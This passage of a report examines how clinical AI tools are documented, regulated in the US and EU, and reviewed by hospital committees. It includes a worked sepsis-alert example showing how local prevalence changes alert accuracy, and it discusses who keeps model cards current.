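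Hospitals may get better software sooner this way, but a clearance number becomes a less reliable guide to what they are running. The software can change several times under the same number, while the published summary still describes the original tests. RAPS notes that the FDA added a section on version control to the final guidance. A buyer can ask for the list of authorised changes and the pass marks, and can require notice before each update. Without notice, staff could keep relying on a local test of a version the manufacturer has already replaced.

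### Instructions for use and technical files in the EU

In the EU, a manufacturer must show that its device meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) before it can apply the CE mark and sell the product. For all but the lowest-risk software, the evidence is checked by a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a national authority. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) lists the main requirements: a clinical evaluation that supports the manufacturer's claims, risk management, a quality management system, usability engineering and a documented development process.

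The hospital receives the instructions for use. Under Annex I of the MDR, these must cover the device's intended purpose, patients and users, as well as its expected performance, contraindications, remaining risks and precautions. For software, they must also state the minimum hardware, network and security requirements. The same rules apply to infusion pumps and surgical lasers, so they do not require a description of training data or accuracy by ethnic group.

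The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk class. Most AI software is in class IIa or IIb. Europe therefore has no equivalent of the 510(k) summary for most AI tools.

The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI. It classes AI medical devices in MDR class IIa and above as high-risk, as Schönfelder and colleagues note. Article 11 requires the manufacturer to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date, and the manufacturer can combine it with its MDR file.

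Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover, at a minimum, the system's design, its testing, the suitability of the performance measures, the risk management system, changes over the product's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It also calls for datasheets describing the training data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. The manufacturer must also describe what it designed the system to optimise. In the care-management case described earlier, an honest answer would have been "total medical spending", which was the fact buyers most needed. But the hospital has no right to see this file, which goes to the notified body and, on request, to the authorities.

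Article 13 governs what the hospital does see. The instructions for use must contain:

- the manufacturer's identity and contact details
- the intended purpose and the level of accuracy, with the measures used
- foreseeable circumstances that could create risks
- performance for particular groups of patients, where appropriate
- information about the input, training and test data, where appropriate
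- changes that the manufacturer planned in advance
- arrangements for human oversight
- the necessary computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance
- how the hospital can collect and interpret the system's logs

This is much closer to a model card than the MDR's own list is. Its weak point is the phrase "where appropriate", which lets manufacturers leave out subgroup results and data descriptions, the two items vendors already tend to omit.

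These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act originally scheduled them for 2 August 2027, and the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. Products already on sale by then are exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes their design. Under a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025, these articles would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and any AI requirements would be left to device law. For now, a European hospital that wants subgroup results has to ask for them.

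Even complete instructions would miss some kinds of unfairness. When the AI Act was still a proposal, *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (van Kolfschooten, 2023) argued that EU rules deal with bias in data and models but not with bias that arises from how people use a device. For example, an app could be equally accurate at every age and still fail older patients who have no smartphone.

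### What regulators and hospitals can see

| | US | EU | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory file | Marketing submission | Technical documentation | The FDA in the US; the notified body and authorities in the EU |
| User document | Labelling | Instructions for use | Customers, and others if the manufacturer publishes it |
| Public record | 510(k) summary or equivalent | Entry in EUDAMED, the EU's device database | Anyone |

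Researchers have mostly studied the public record, because they can obtain it. Information missing from that record may still be in the regulatory file or the user guide. Aidoc's revised model card, for example, refers readers to a user guide behind a login page. These gaps in the public record matter less to a hospital that already owns the product than to one still comparing products.

### How complete the European record is

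In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues examined 14 CE-marked radiology products, all in class IIb. In January 2023, they collected available information from vendors' websites, EUDAMED, an independent product listing and open-access papers with a co-author from the company. They then scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for a full answer, half a point for a partial answer and zero for missing information.

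The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vara, a breast screening product, scored highest, with 33.5 out of 55 points. The three lowest-scoring products had no open-access papers.

| Information at least partly public | Products (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Input data and predicted output | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Suitable medical settings | 6 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
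| Performance across demographic groups | 5 |
| Performance at different sites | 4 |
| Potential harm from errors | 1 |
| Monitoring for possible bias | 0 |

A buyer could thus learn what every product was meant to do, but could rarely find out whether it had worked equally well in different hospitals. EUDAMED was little help, because only four of the products were in it and their entries had no information about design, development or testing. Registration was voluntary at the time and only started to become compulsory in May 2026.

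The exact percentages call for some caution because one researcher did all the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website. Every question also carried the same weight, so patients' consent to the use of their data counted as much as the performance results. A different set of questions could change the ranking of the products but would be unlikely to turn a median of 29% into a good result.

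### How complete the US record is

Lin and colleagues studied a much larger group, all 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed as cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Six researchers read the public decision summaries and recorded the information in each one.

| Item in the public summary | Devices reporting it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
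| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 8.7% |
| PPV | 6.2% |
| Demographics of the study participants | 4.5% |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, so Aidoc's test on 220 scans was fairly typical. Only three summaries reported patient outcomes.

A missing sensitivity figure is sometimes less serious than it looks, because the FDA's list includes whole scanners and other equipment with an AI component, and sensitivity is not a natural measure for software that sharpens an image. A count of the triage and detection products whose summaries omitted it would have been useful. But most summaries also omitted sample size and participants' demographics, which matter for almost any clinical test.

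Safety reporting seems to depend on the type of review. Among devices that went through the 510(k) route, 27% had summaries that reported a safety assessment, compared with 55% of those that went through the De Novo route. The FDA uses De Novo review for new kinds of device, and the manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predecessor. There were only 20 De Novo devices, so the difference is imprecise, but it fits the idea that companies publish more when the review is more demanding.

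Hospitals can also search the FDA's public databases of adverse events and recalls. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports involving 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times. One recall was for a documentation fault, missing precautionary statements. A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe, because staff may not realise that an AI error contributed to a missed diagnosis.

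*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined the clinical evidence behind every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. The researchers ran an automated PubMed search for studies of outcomes and extracted trial registration numbers from FDA summary pages. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had registered trials, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine.

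The title overstates what this method can establish. The search could miss a trial that the FDA summary did not mention, or a paper that used a different product name. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, while Lin and colleagues found research papers on 272 devices in a list about half as long. The counts probably differ mainly because Lin and colleagues accepted any paper that analysed a device's performance, whereas the later count by Abulibdeh and colleagues covered papers from registered trials. The figure of three should therefore be read as a minimum. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of devices would still lack evidence of this kind.

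This review also did not measure how complete the documents were, so a manufacturer could publish an excellent summary of a retrospective accuracy test and still count as having no trial. For a purchasing committee, this means that an empty "clinical trials" field, like the one on Aidoc's card, is normal for an imaging product and usually reflects a lack of trials more than poor record-keeping.

### Whether the record has improved

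The FDA made recommendations on transparency and bias in 2021, and Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before then with later ones.

| Reported or available | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Whether the study was retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Efficacy results | 23.8% | 35.8% |
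| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Reporting on bias became almost eight times as common, but four in five of the newer summaries still did not cover it. The drop in related papers may be temporary, because researchers had less time to publish on newer devices. The drop in safety reporting is more worrying, but it could partly reflect a change in the products. Some of the assessments covered electrical safety, which matters for a scanner but not for software that a hospital installs on its own computers.

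The comparison cannot show that the FDA's recommendations caused the improvements, because public concern about biased algorithms was growing at the same time, and journals and buyers were asking for more information. It also cannot show whether the January 2025 draft has made a difference, since all 691 devices predate it. The review by Abulibdeh and colleagues includes devices from 2025, but it counted trials rather than scoring the summaries.

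## How hospitals use checklists to approve a tool

FDA clearance allows a manufacturer to sell a tool, and a model card helps a buyer compare it with others. Whether a hospital should use the tool depends on its patients, its staffing and how its nurses and doctors already handle the problem the tool addresses. Many hospitals therefore run their own review before staff start using it.

The Health AI Partnership, a group of US health systems and advisers, mapped how these reviews work. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 people for it, 70 of them at the partner organisations. From the interviews they drew eight points at which a hospital has to make a decision:

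1. Choose a problem worth solving.
2. Decide whether an AI product could help to solve it, and whether to build or buy one.
3. Define what would count as success.
4. Design the new workflow.
5. Test the product on site, then adopt or abandon it.
6. Roll it out and train the staff.
7. Monitor it.
8. Update it or take it out of use.

Interviewees thought a hospital should start with the problem it wants to solve, because simple rules often work as well as AI and are cheaper and easier to understand. Hospitals often start with a product instead. Vendors frequently approach them, and a clinical leader who knows a vendor can begin a purchase that nobody evaluates centrally. Some hospitals set up organisation-wide committees to prevent this.

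Four health systems have published accounts of how their committees work: UW Health at the University of Wisconsin, Duke Health, Stanford Health Care and UC Davis Health. All four are academic centres, so the accounts show what a well-staffed hospital can do. People involved in the reviews wrote most of the accounts, which may therefore be slightly too favourable.

### The request

UW Health began with a separate working group for each tool, as Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. The groups knew their subjects well, but nobody had an overview of all the models or held them to one standard. UW Health therefore added a central committee that every new proposal must go through.

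The person who wants the tool answers the basic questions on an intake form before the committee discusses the proposal. If the committee decides to pursue the idea, it appoints a subcommittee with the right expertise to fill in the rest, and it can't approve a model until the form is complete. This keeps specialists from spending weeks on a proposal that the committee would reject because of its purpose.

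The form is based on five principles. The model must be tested on UW's own live data, and clinicians must check the results against a label that suits the intended use. The clinicians' check might have revealed that the care-management product predicted spending instead of need. Besides accuracy, UW wants operational measures, including the alarm rate and the "work-up to detection ratio", the number of patients staff must assess to find one who has the condition. The other principles are that a score should lead to an action wherever possible, that someone should monitor it, and that the ethics of medical care apply throughout.

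UC Davis first checks whether the organisation is ready for a tool. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) sets out two lists, and a proposal must satisfy the S.M.A.R.T. list (specific, measurable, aligned, realistic, transformative) before the committee considers how good the model is. Most of the S.M.A.R.T. questions are about business objectives and support from the departments affected. A harder question is whether the hospital can separate the tool's effect from other changes in the workflow and from trends that would have happened anyway. A sponsor who thinks about this before go-live can start the tool on some wards first and compare them with the rest, but it is usually too late to set up that comparison afterwards.

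The systems differ on which tools need a review. Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including formulas that experts wrote by hand, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. UW's committee covers tools that affect clinical care but does not necessarily review AI inside an FDA-approved device if UW cannot modify the model and its performance is well characterised.

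UW's exemption is risky for image triage. Fewer than a quarter of the public FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave a sensitivity, so "well characterised" may be hard to establish. Even a model that nobody can modify will have a different PPV in a department that sees fewer bleeds. Duke's form is safer because it lists extra evidence for FDA-cleared algorithms, including results from a test environment and how staff have configured the software. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that their committee may not know about AI built into a larger product if the vendor does not market it as an algorithm.

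### Who decides, and how often they refuse

Duke's committee is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists doctors, nurses, biostatisticians, a hospital lawyer and the head of the board that approves research on patients among the members. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports 52 algorithms under oversight in 2022, but not how many the committee had refused.

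Stanford separates the people who assess a tool from those who decide on it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024; FURM stands for "fair, useful and reliable models") describes the process. Clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists each examine one aspect of the tool. Leaders of the health system and the medical school then meet monthly to read the reports and choose which tools to support.

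| Health system | Who reviews | What they judge | What has stopped a tool | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health | Central committee with clinical, data science, IT, ethics and equity expertise; a subcommittee for each tool | Accuracy on local data, alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness, outcomes | Poor performance before clinical use | Nine applications: ten deployments, two retirements, one tool never deployed |
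| Duke Health | ABCDS committee and three subcommittees | Clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, regulatory compliance, transparency | Not reported | 52 algorithms under oversight in 2022 |
| Stanford Health Care | Specialists assess; senior leaders decide | Usefulness, cost and ethics, then feasibility and impact | Too few patients; high costs | Six assessed, two advanced |
| UC Davis Health | Clinicians, biostatisticians, epidemiologists, IT, operations, equity and compliance staff | Strategic fit, then safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence | Lack of support from the departments affected; doubts about fairness | 20 evaluated, 14 approved, one declined, one decommissioned |

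UW's deployments outnumber its applications because the committee counts a replacement model as a new deployment. Some of UC Davis's 14 approvals depended on a successful pilot. The UC Davis committee sent 11 models to the health system's data scientists and statisticians for closer examination. Williams and colleagues do not account for the remaining four or five.

Outright refusals were therefore rare at UW and UC Davis, but the reviews may have had effects that these totals don't show. Sponsors who see the questions in advance may drop weak proposals, and models may improve during review. Stanford advanced a smaller share, perhaps because it assesses some ideas before anyone has built the workflow, when they are easier to reject.

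Who sits on the committee affects which faults it can find. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that business administrators who knew too little about patient care typically evaluated algorithms, and they insisted that clinicians take part. A clinician can notice problems that an administrator checking a model card for blank fields would miss, such as an alert that would arrive after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

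### Matching the review to the risk

A thorough review is slow. Stanford had enough staff to finish one assessment a month, counting each of the three FURM stages as a separate assessment. Callahan and colleagues calculated that two must be in progress at any time to keep up that pace, so each takes about two months. Twelve assessments a year would take at most four tools through all three stages, and reviewing a collection the size of Duke's would take 13 years.

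Hospitals therefore need a way to decide which tools need a full review. UC Davis's second list, S.A.F.E. (safety, accuracy, fairness, evidence), begins with a risk category from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs care |
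|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest risk. A sepsis alert that sends a nurse to fetch a doctor would fall in category III, because sepsis can kill within hours and the alert drives the next step in care. The committee uses the category to decide how much evidence to demand. The category does not depend on the tool's accuracy, and a bad category I tool can still waste a great deal of time.

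The grid does not suit an AI scribe, which drafts a note rather than assessing a condition. Stanford handled a similar case by shortening the assessment. When staff wanted to use the language model GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team judged a simulation and financial projections unnecessary and examined only the ethics before a pilot. Duke has a "fast track" version of its forms.

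### Reading the evidence

The reviewers next read the documents described in the earlier sections, if they can get them. Hospital staff told Kim and colleagues that they looked for results in different groups of patients, validation on patients like their own, and the data behind the model. They struggled to find this material for tools the hospital had not built itself, because vendors often did not have it or would not share it. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before HTI-1 required disclosure from EHR companies. Its repeal may bring back some of this difficulty.

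Published checklists for this stage overlap a good deal. UC Davis's S.A.F.E. questions include whether the developer trained and tested the model on similar enough patients, whether it is calibrated, and whether later studies support or contradict what the manufacturer told the FDA. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* covers fairness in more depth, with 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, organised by the Health AI Partnership's eight decision points. An existing tool needs more because the hospital has to check that a product developed elsewhere suits its setting. CHAI (2025) has a Responsible AI Checklist that developers and hospital teams fill in and summarise for executives.

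Few of these questions have a pass mark. UC Davis's reviewers decide whether a model is "acceptably accurate relative to the degree of risk", and two careful committees could disagree about that. Duke has tried to reduce such disagreement with a guide, described in *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*, that standardises its evaluation criteria so that reviewers judge tools more objectively. The effort is worthwhile because the reviewers who applied research checklists to radiotherapy papers agreed no more often than chance.

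### Whether the tool would be useful

At Stanford, a tool can fail review for reasons other than its accuracy. The first FURM stage includes a computer simulation of the workflow, which combines the model's performance with the capacity of the staff who would respond to it. For example, if a model flags 20 patients a week for a clinic with five free appointments, a better model that correctly flags 25 would not help more patients unless the clinic expanded. The team also projects costs and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems.

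Callahan and colleagues report the results for the first six tools.

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Could it pay for itself? | Advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Improve documentation and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Measure calcium in the heart's arteries on existing CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
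| Detect sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Detect a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |

The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer tool needed full-time nurses to contact patients, which was too expensive for the three types of cancer it covered, though adding other types might have changed that. For the sepsis tool, the cost of missed cases, such as longer stays, far exceeded the benefit of the cases it would catch. Callahan and colleagues give no reason for holding back the calcium tool, but the ethics review had raised the question of who would follow up on the scores.

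Stanford does not require a tool to make a profit, and leaders can choose to fund one that loses money. But both tools that advanced could pay for themselves, and all three that needed outside money did not advance. Six tools are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a risk that financial review favours a billing tool over a sepsis alert. The ethics reviewers warned that the billing tool could raise patients' costs.

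A model card could not have supplied most of these reasons, because a developer cannot know how many patients with lung cancer a hospital treats or what its nurses cost. But the sepsis decision also relied on performance data available at the time, and a wrong sensitivity on the card would have made the financial projection wrong too.

### Local validation and the silent trial

A hospital usually tests a promising tool on its own past records first. This is quick, but old records can mislead. A laboratory result timestamped 10:00 may not have been available to the model until 10:40, so the model looks faster in the test than it will be on the ward.

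A silent trial exposes this kind of fault. The tool runs on current patients and records its predictions, but staff do not see them. According to Callahan and colleagues, Stanford checks whether the model takes in data and produces output as intended, whether both match the results from past records, and whether either changes during the trial. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reports that Duke has a silent phase too. *DEPLOYR* describes Stanford's software for running such trials and its use in testing 12 models that predict laboratory results. It concludes from the variation in the models' live performance that hospitals need silent trials.

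Hiding a sepsis alert from clinicians during testing also makes the measurement of its accuracy more reliable. Clinicians who see the alert may respond by placing the orders that define a sepsis case, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

The trial needs a correct answer to compare with each prediction. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that labels in past records can be inaccurate, and some hospitals have clinicians read patients' charts instead, which can take many months. The trial also cannot test whether nurses will act on the alerts. Stanford therefore follows it with a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the output and respond to it. The team sometimes assigns patients at random to measure the effect on outcomes.

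### Approval with conditions

Approval often comes with conditions. In Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a pre-launch review form, the team recommends whether to proceed and lists the evidence. Suggested items include results from current patients, a chart review of a small representative group, the likely effect of false alarms and missed cases, a training plan, screenshots of what staff will see, and a model fact sheet with instructions for finding it. The team also proposes how often to monitor the tool and what would lead Duke to update or withdraw it. The committee may require a formal research protocol before clinical use.

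The fact sheet is one of more than a dozen items. So at Duke, the model card is part of the case for approval, and the hospital must also give it to its staff.

Stanford names three owners for each tool: a representative of the clinical service, someone responsible for the budget and someone responsible for the software. This may be the most useful condition, because a threshold for action only helps if someone has the job of checking whether it has been reached.

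A hospital can also abandon a tool at this point. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that they did so when a tool had lost its value, could not be implemented, did not work with other systems, cost too much or failed in a pilot. They also said that hospitals lacked a standard way to make the decision.

### One alert on the checklist

In this example, a hospital is considering the invented sepsis alert from the model card section. The developer tested the alert at another hospital, where sepsis is more common. The table shows how UC Davis's S.A.F.E. questions, in shortened form, apply to the alert.

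| Question | Answer from the model card | Answer from local data |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk category? | Prompts a nurse to fetch a doctor for possible sepsis: category III | None needed |
| Are the test patients similar enough? | 10% had sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
| Are these the right measures of accuracy? | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%, PPV 47% | PPV 14%, with 114 alerts per 1,000 patients, if sensitivity and specificity hold |
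| Is it calibrated? | The developer's calibration results, if included | Whether about a fifth of patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop sepsis here |
| Is it as good as existing methods? | A comparison with a standard score, if the developer made one | How many of the cases staff already recognise, and how early |
| Is it fair to vulnerable groups? | Results by group in the developer's test | Results by group here, once there are enough cases |
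| Has anyone identified and reduced the potential harms? | Known limits and warnings | Whether staff can answer every alert, and what happens to the four missed patients per 1,000 |
| What is the published evidence? | Studies and any FDA clearance | None needed |
| Is it acceptably accurate for the risk? | No answer | The committee's judgement |

If the hospital admits 50 patients a day, staff will receive about six alerts daily. At 20 minutes each, they will spend just under two hours a day responding. That comes to almost two and a half hours for each sepsis patient the alert correctly flags, compared with about 43 minutes at the developer's test site.

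The comparison with existing methods matters more, but the card can't show whether the alert improves on them. The alert flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis in every 1,000. If nurses had already recognised 12 of the 16, the alert would help with only four, or one for about every 28 alerts. If they had recognised none, it would help with all 16, or one for about every seven alerts. The PPV is 14% in both cases. A hospital can tell the two cases apart in a silent trial by comparing the time of each hidden alert with the time a doctor first ordered treatment.

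The trial must be long enough to estimate the alert's sensitivity. After 1,000 patients, or 20 days, the hospital would have seen about 20 cases of sepsis. If the alert caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. After 5,000 patients, or 100 days, the same detection rate would narrow the range to 71% to 87%. The PPV can be estimated sooner because alerts are more common than cases. If 16 of 114 alerts were correct after 20 days, the range would already be 9% to 22%.

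Fairness takes the longest to test. If a minority group makes up 15% of patients and has sepsis at the same rate as everyone else, the hospital will see about 15 cases in that group in 100 days. If the tool catches 12 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The hospital could miss a serious difference between groups, so the developer's results by group are still valuable even when the hospital runs its own trial.

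The checklist helps a committee ask the right local questions, but its members still have to weigh the answers. They could reasonably approve a pilot of the alert in the emergency department, with a named owner and a date to review the results, if sepsis is more common there. They could also reasonably refuse if the silent trial showed that nurses usually noticed the patients with sepsis before the alert fired.

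### Standards for the hospital itself

Each of these committees designed its own process. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has since worked with CHAI on common guidance. Their *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, has seven elements. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of governance frameworks, describes the guidance as emphasizing risk-based management, multidisciplinary committees, and accountability.

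CHAI turned the guidance into playbooks in June 2026, with contributions from more than 100 healthcare organisations. A week later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. The headings of the guidance, the playbooks and the certification correspond roughly as follows.

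| Subject | Guidance, 2025 (seven elements) | CHAI playbooks, 2026 (eight elements) | Certification, 2026 (five areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | AI policies and governance structures | AI policy; organisational structure; resources | Governance |
| Data and privacy | Patient privacy and transparency; data security and data use protections | Responsible data management and use | Effective data management |
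| Risk | Risk and bias assessment | Risk and impact assessments | Risk and bias reduction |
| Performance | Ongoing quality monitoring | Management of the AI lifecycle | Monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, effectiveness and responsible use |
| Incidents | Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | No separate element | No separate area |
| Suppliers | No separate element | Third-party management | No separate area |
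| Staff | Education and training | Education, training and feedback | Transparency, education and training |

In blinded reporting, a hospital shares what went wrong without identifying the patient or itself. Such reports could help a great deal, since a single hospital may see too few failures to recognise a pattern. Supplier management is just as important for hospitals that buy their tools, because a contract may soon be their only way to obtain the facts that HTI-1 required. A hospital may still have to address both under a broader heading of the certification.

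Hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals with special Medicare status) and health systems can apply for the certificate. They must show that they have the governance, safeguards, monitoring and education to use AI responsibly. The Joint Commission does not validate or certify any AI product, so a certified hospital could run a worse sepsis alert than an uncertified one, such as the invented alert with its PPV of 14%.

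Certifying a hospital's process instead of a product limits what a patient or vendor can learn from the certificate. It is still a reasonable choice, because a tool that is right for one hospital may be wrong for the next, and a product certificate would not settle whether the tool suits a particular hospital. The weakness is that a hospital can have a complete process on paper and apply it badly. Evidence that certified hospitals reject more poor tools, or detect failures sooner, would address this concern.

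Healthcare Innovation's report on the launch does not give the number of certified hospitals. Baptist Health's chief digital officer welcomed the programme and said that many other health systems had been waiting for it.

### How common local review is

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had used such data to test for bias. This means that about 40% of all hospitals had tested a model's accuracy locally and about 29% had tested for bias.

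The accuracy figure in ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey was 82%, so practice may well have improved in a year. But the two figures may not count the same activity, and neither shows what the hospitals did. A hospital that ran a 100-day silent trial and one that looked through 30 old records could both truthfully report an evaluation.

Many organisations also make decisions on generative AI centrally. In *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024), 22 of 36 respondents from academic research institutions said theirs did. These institutions probably have more formal governance than the average hospital, so the share among hospitals nationally may be lower.

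Small and independent hospitals do less local evaluation. Nong and colleagues found that it was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models. Those hospitals have the money, colleagues or data scientists the work requires. Kim and colleagues argue that only the largest research and teaching systems are well equipped to evaluate a vendor's AI. They mainly interviewed people at large organisations, so this is more an informed opinion than a finding about small hospitals.

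Cost plausibly makes it harder for small hospitals to adopt these tools. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that fitting a single model into a hospital's workflow costs more than $200,000. A large system can spread that cost over thousands of patients, but a small hospital must hold the same meetings and fill in the same forms for far fewer.

Even with more money, a small hospital could take too long to test a tool. A hospital that admits 10 patients a day would need 500 days to match the 5,000 patients in the longer silent trial above, and the vendor might replace the model before the trial ended. Small hospitals could pool their results, as members of a health system can. But a tool can perform differently from one hospital to the next, as Epic's sepsis model did, so the average may look good even if the tool works badly at one of them.

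A small hospital can answer some of the most important questions with limited resources. Before signing a contract, it can count its sepsis cases for the past year, put that prevalence into the PPV formula and estimate the number of alerts. It can then run the tool silently for a few weeks and ask a doctor to read the charts of the patients it flagged. This would show whether most of the alerts would be false and whether staff had already noticed the patients who really were ill, but it would not establish the tool's sensitivity or fairness.

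## Who keeps the documents up to date

A hospital approves one version of a tool, with one alert threshold, for one group of patients. Any of these can change within months, and the documents should then change too. Keeping them current is hard because the developer, the EHR company and several hospital departments each learn of different changes.

### Who does what at each stage

In the table, the owner is the member of hospital staff responsible for the tool.

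| Stage | Document | Who writes it | Who should check it | Who should revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Datasheet | Developer | The hospital, if it receives a copy | Developer, when it adds or relabels data |
| Sale of a medical device | Labelling or instructions for use | Manufacturer | FDA in the US; notified body in the EU | Manufacturer |
| Supply with health records software | Source attributes | EHR company | Hospital's AI committee | EHR company, by law until 28 December 2026 |
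| Public listing | Registry card | Developer | Registry, for completeness | Developer |
| Approval | Checklist and local test results | Sponsor and specialist reviewers | Committee | Owner, after each new test |
| Launch | Staff fact sheet and inventory entry | Owner | Committee | Owner |
| Routine use | Monitoring record | Owner, with informatics staff | Committee, at set intervals | Owner, after each check |
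| Update | New card and list of changes | Developer | Owner, by testing the new version | Developer; owner adds local results |
| Withdrawal | Final inventory status | Owner | Committee | Nobody; the hospital keeps it as a record |

US law determines who revises the device documents and, for a few more weeks, the source attributes. Hospitals and vendors have to agree on who revises the rest. A hospital that names owners, as Stanford does, can still leave updates unassigned unless it gives one owner the specific job of editing the documents.

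Many hospitals seem to plan poorly for maintaining AI tools once they are in use. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them, even at large academic centres. One interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this neglect may be strategic, because a hospital is not always liable for harm it can claim not to have known about.

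National survey figures look much better. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after launch. But *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from ASTP (also known as ONC), reports that fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital could also count itself among the 79% after checking one model once, which is close to what some interviewees described. A quarter of hospitals said four or more bodies were accountable for evaluation. That may mean oversight is thorough, or that each body leaves the upkeep to the others.

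UW Health keeps each tool's subcommittee in place after launch. Liao and colleagues report that the subcommittees meet at set intervals and have replaced some models with better ones by changing the algorithm, changing the predicted outcome or retraining the model. Any of these changes would make the old card wrong. Tools that predate the central committee go through a shorter review to bring them under a subcommittee too. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began building and deploying algorithms in 2019 but only began monitoring in earnest, with a plan for each algorithm, in spring 2024.

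### Events that should trigger a revision

| Event | What becomes wrong on the card | Who usually knows first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Potentially every performance figure | Developer |
| Changed alert threshold | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and number of alerts | Staff who configure the tool |
| New patient group, such as a newly acquired hospital | Prevalence, PPV and possibly the intended use | Department that extends the tool |
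| Changed data feed, such as a new laboratory analyser | Input definitions and possibly calibration | Laboratory or IT staff |
| Measured fall in performance | Local results | Staff who monitor the tool |
| Incident | Warnings and known limits | Staff who treat the patient |

In most of these cases, one person learns of the change and another edits the card. A laboratory manager who replaces an analyser may not know that a sepsis model uses its results. Hospitals already have forms for requesting changes to laboratory systems and EHR fields, and could add a question about which AI tools the change affects.

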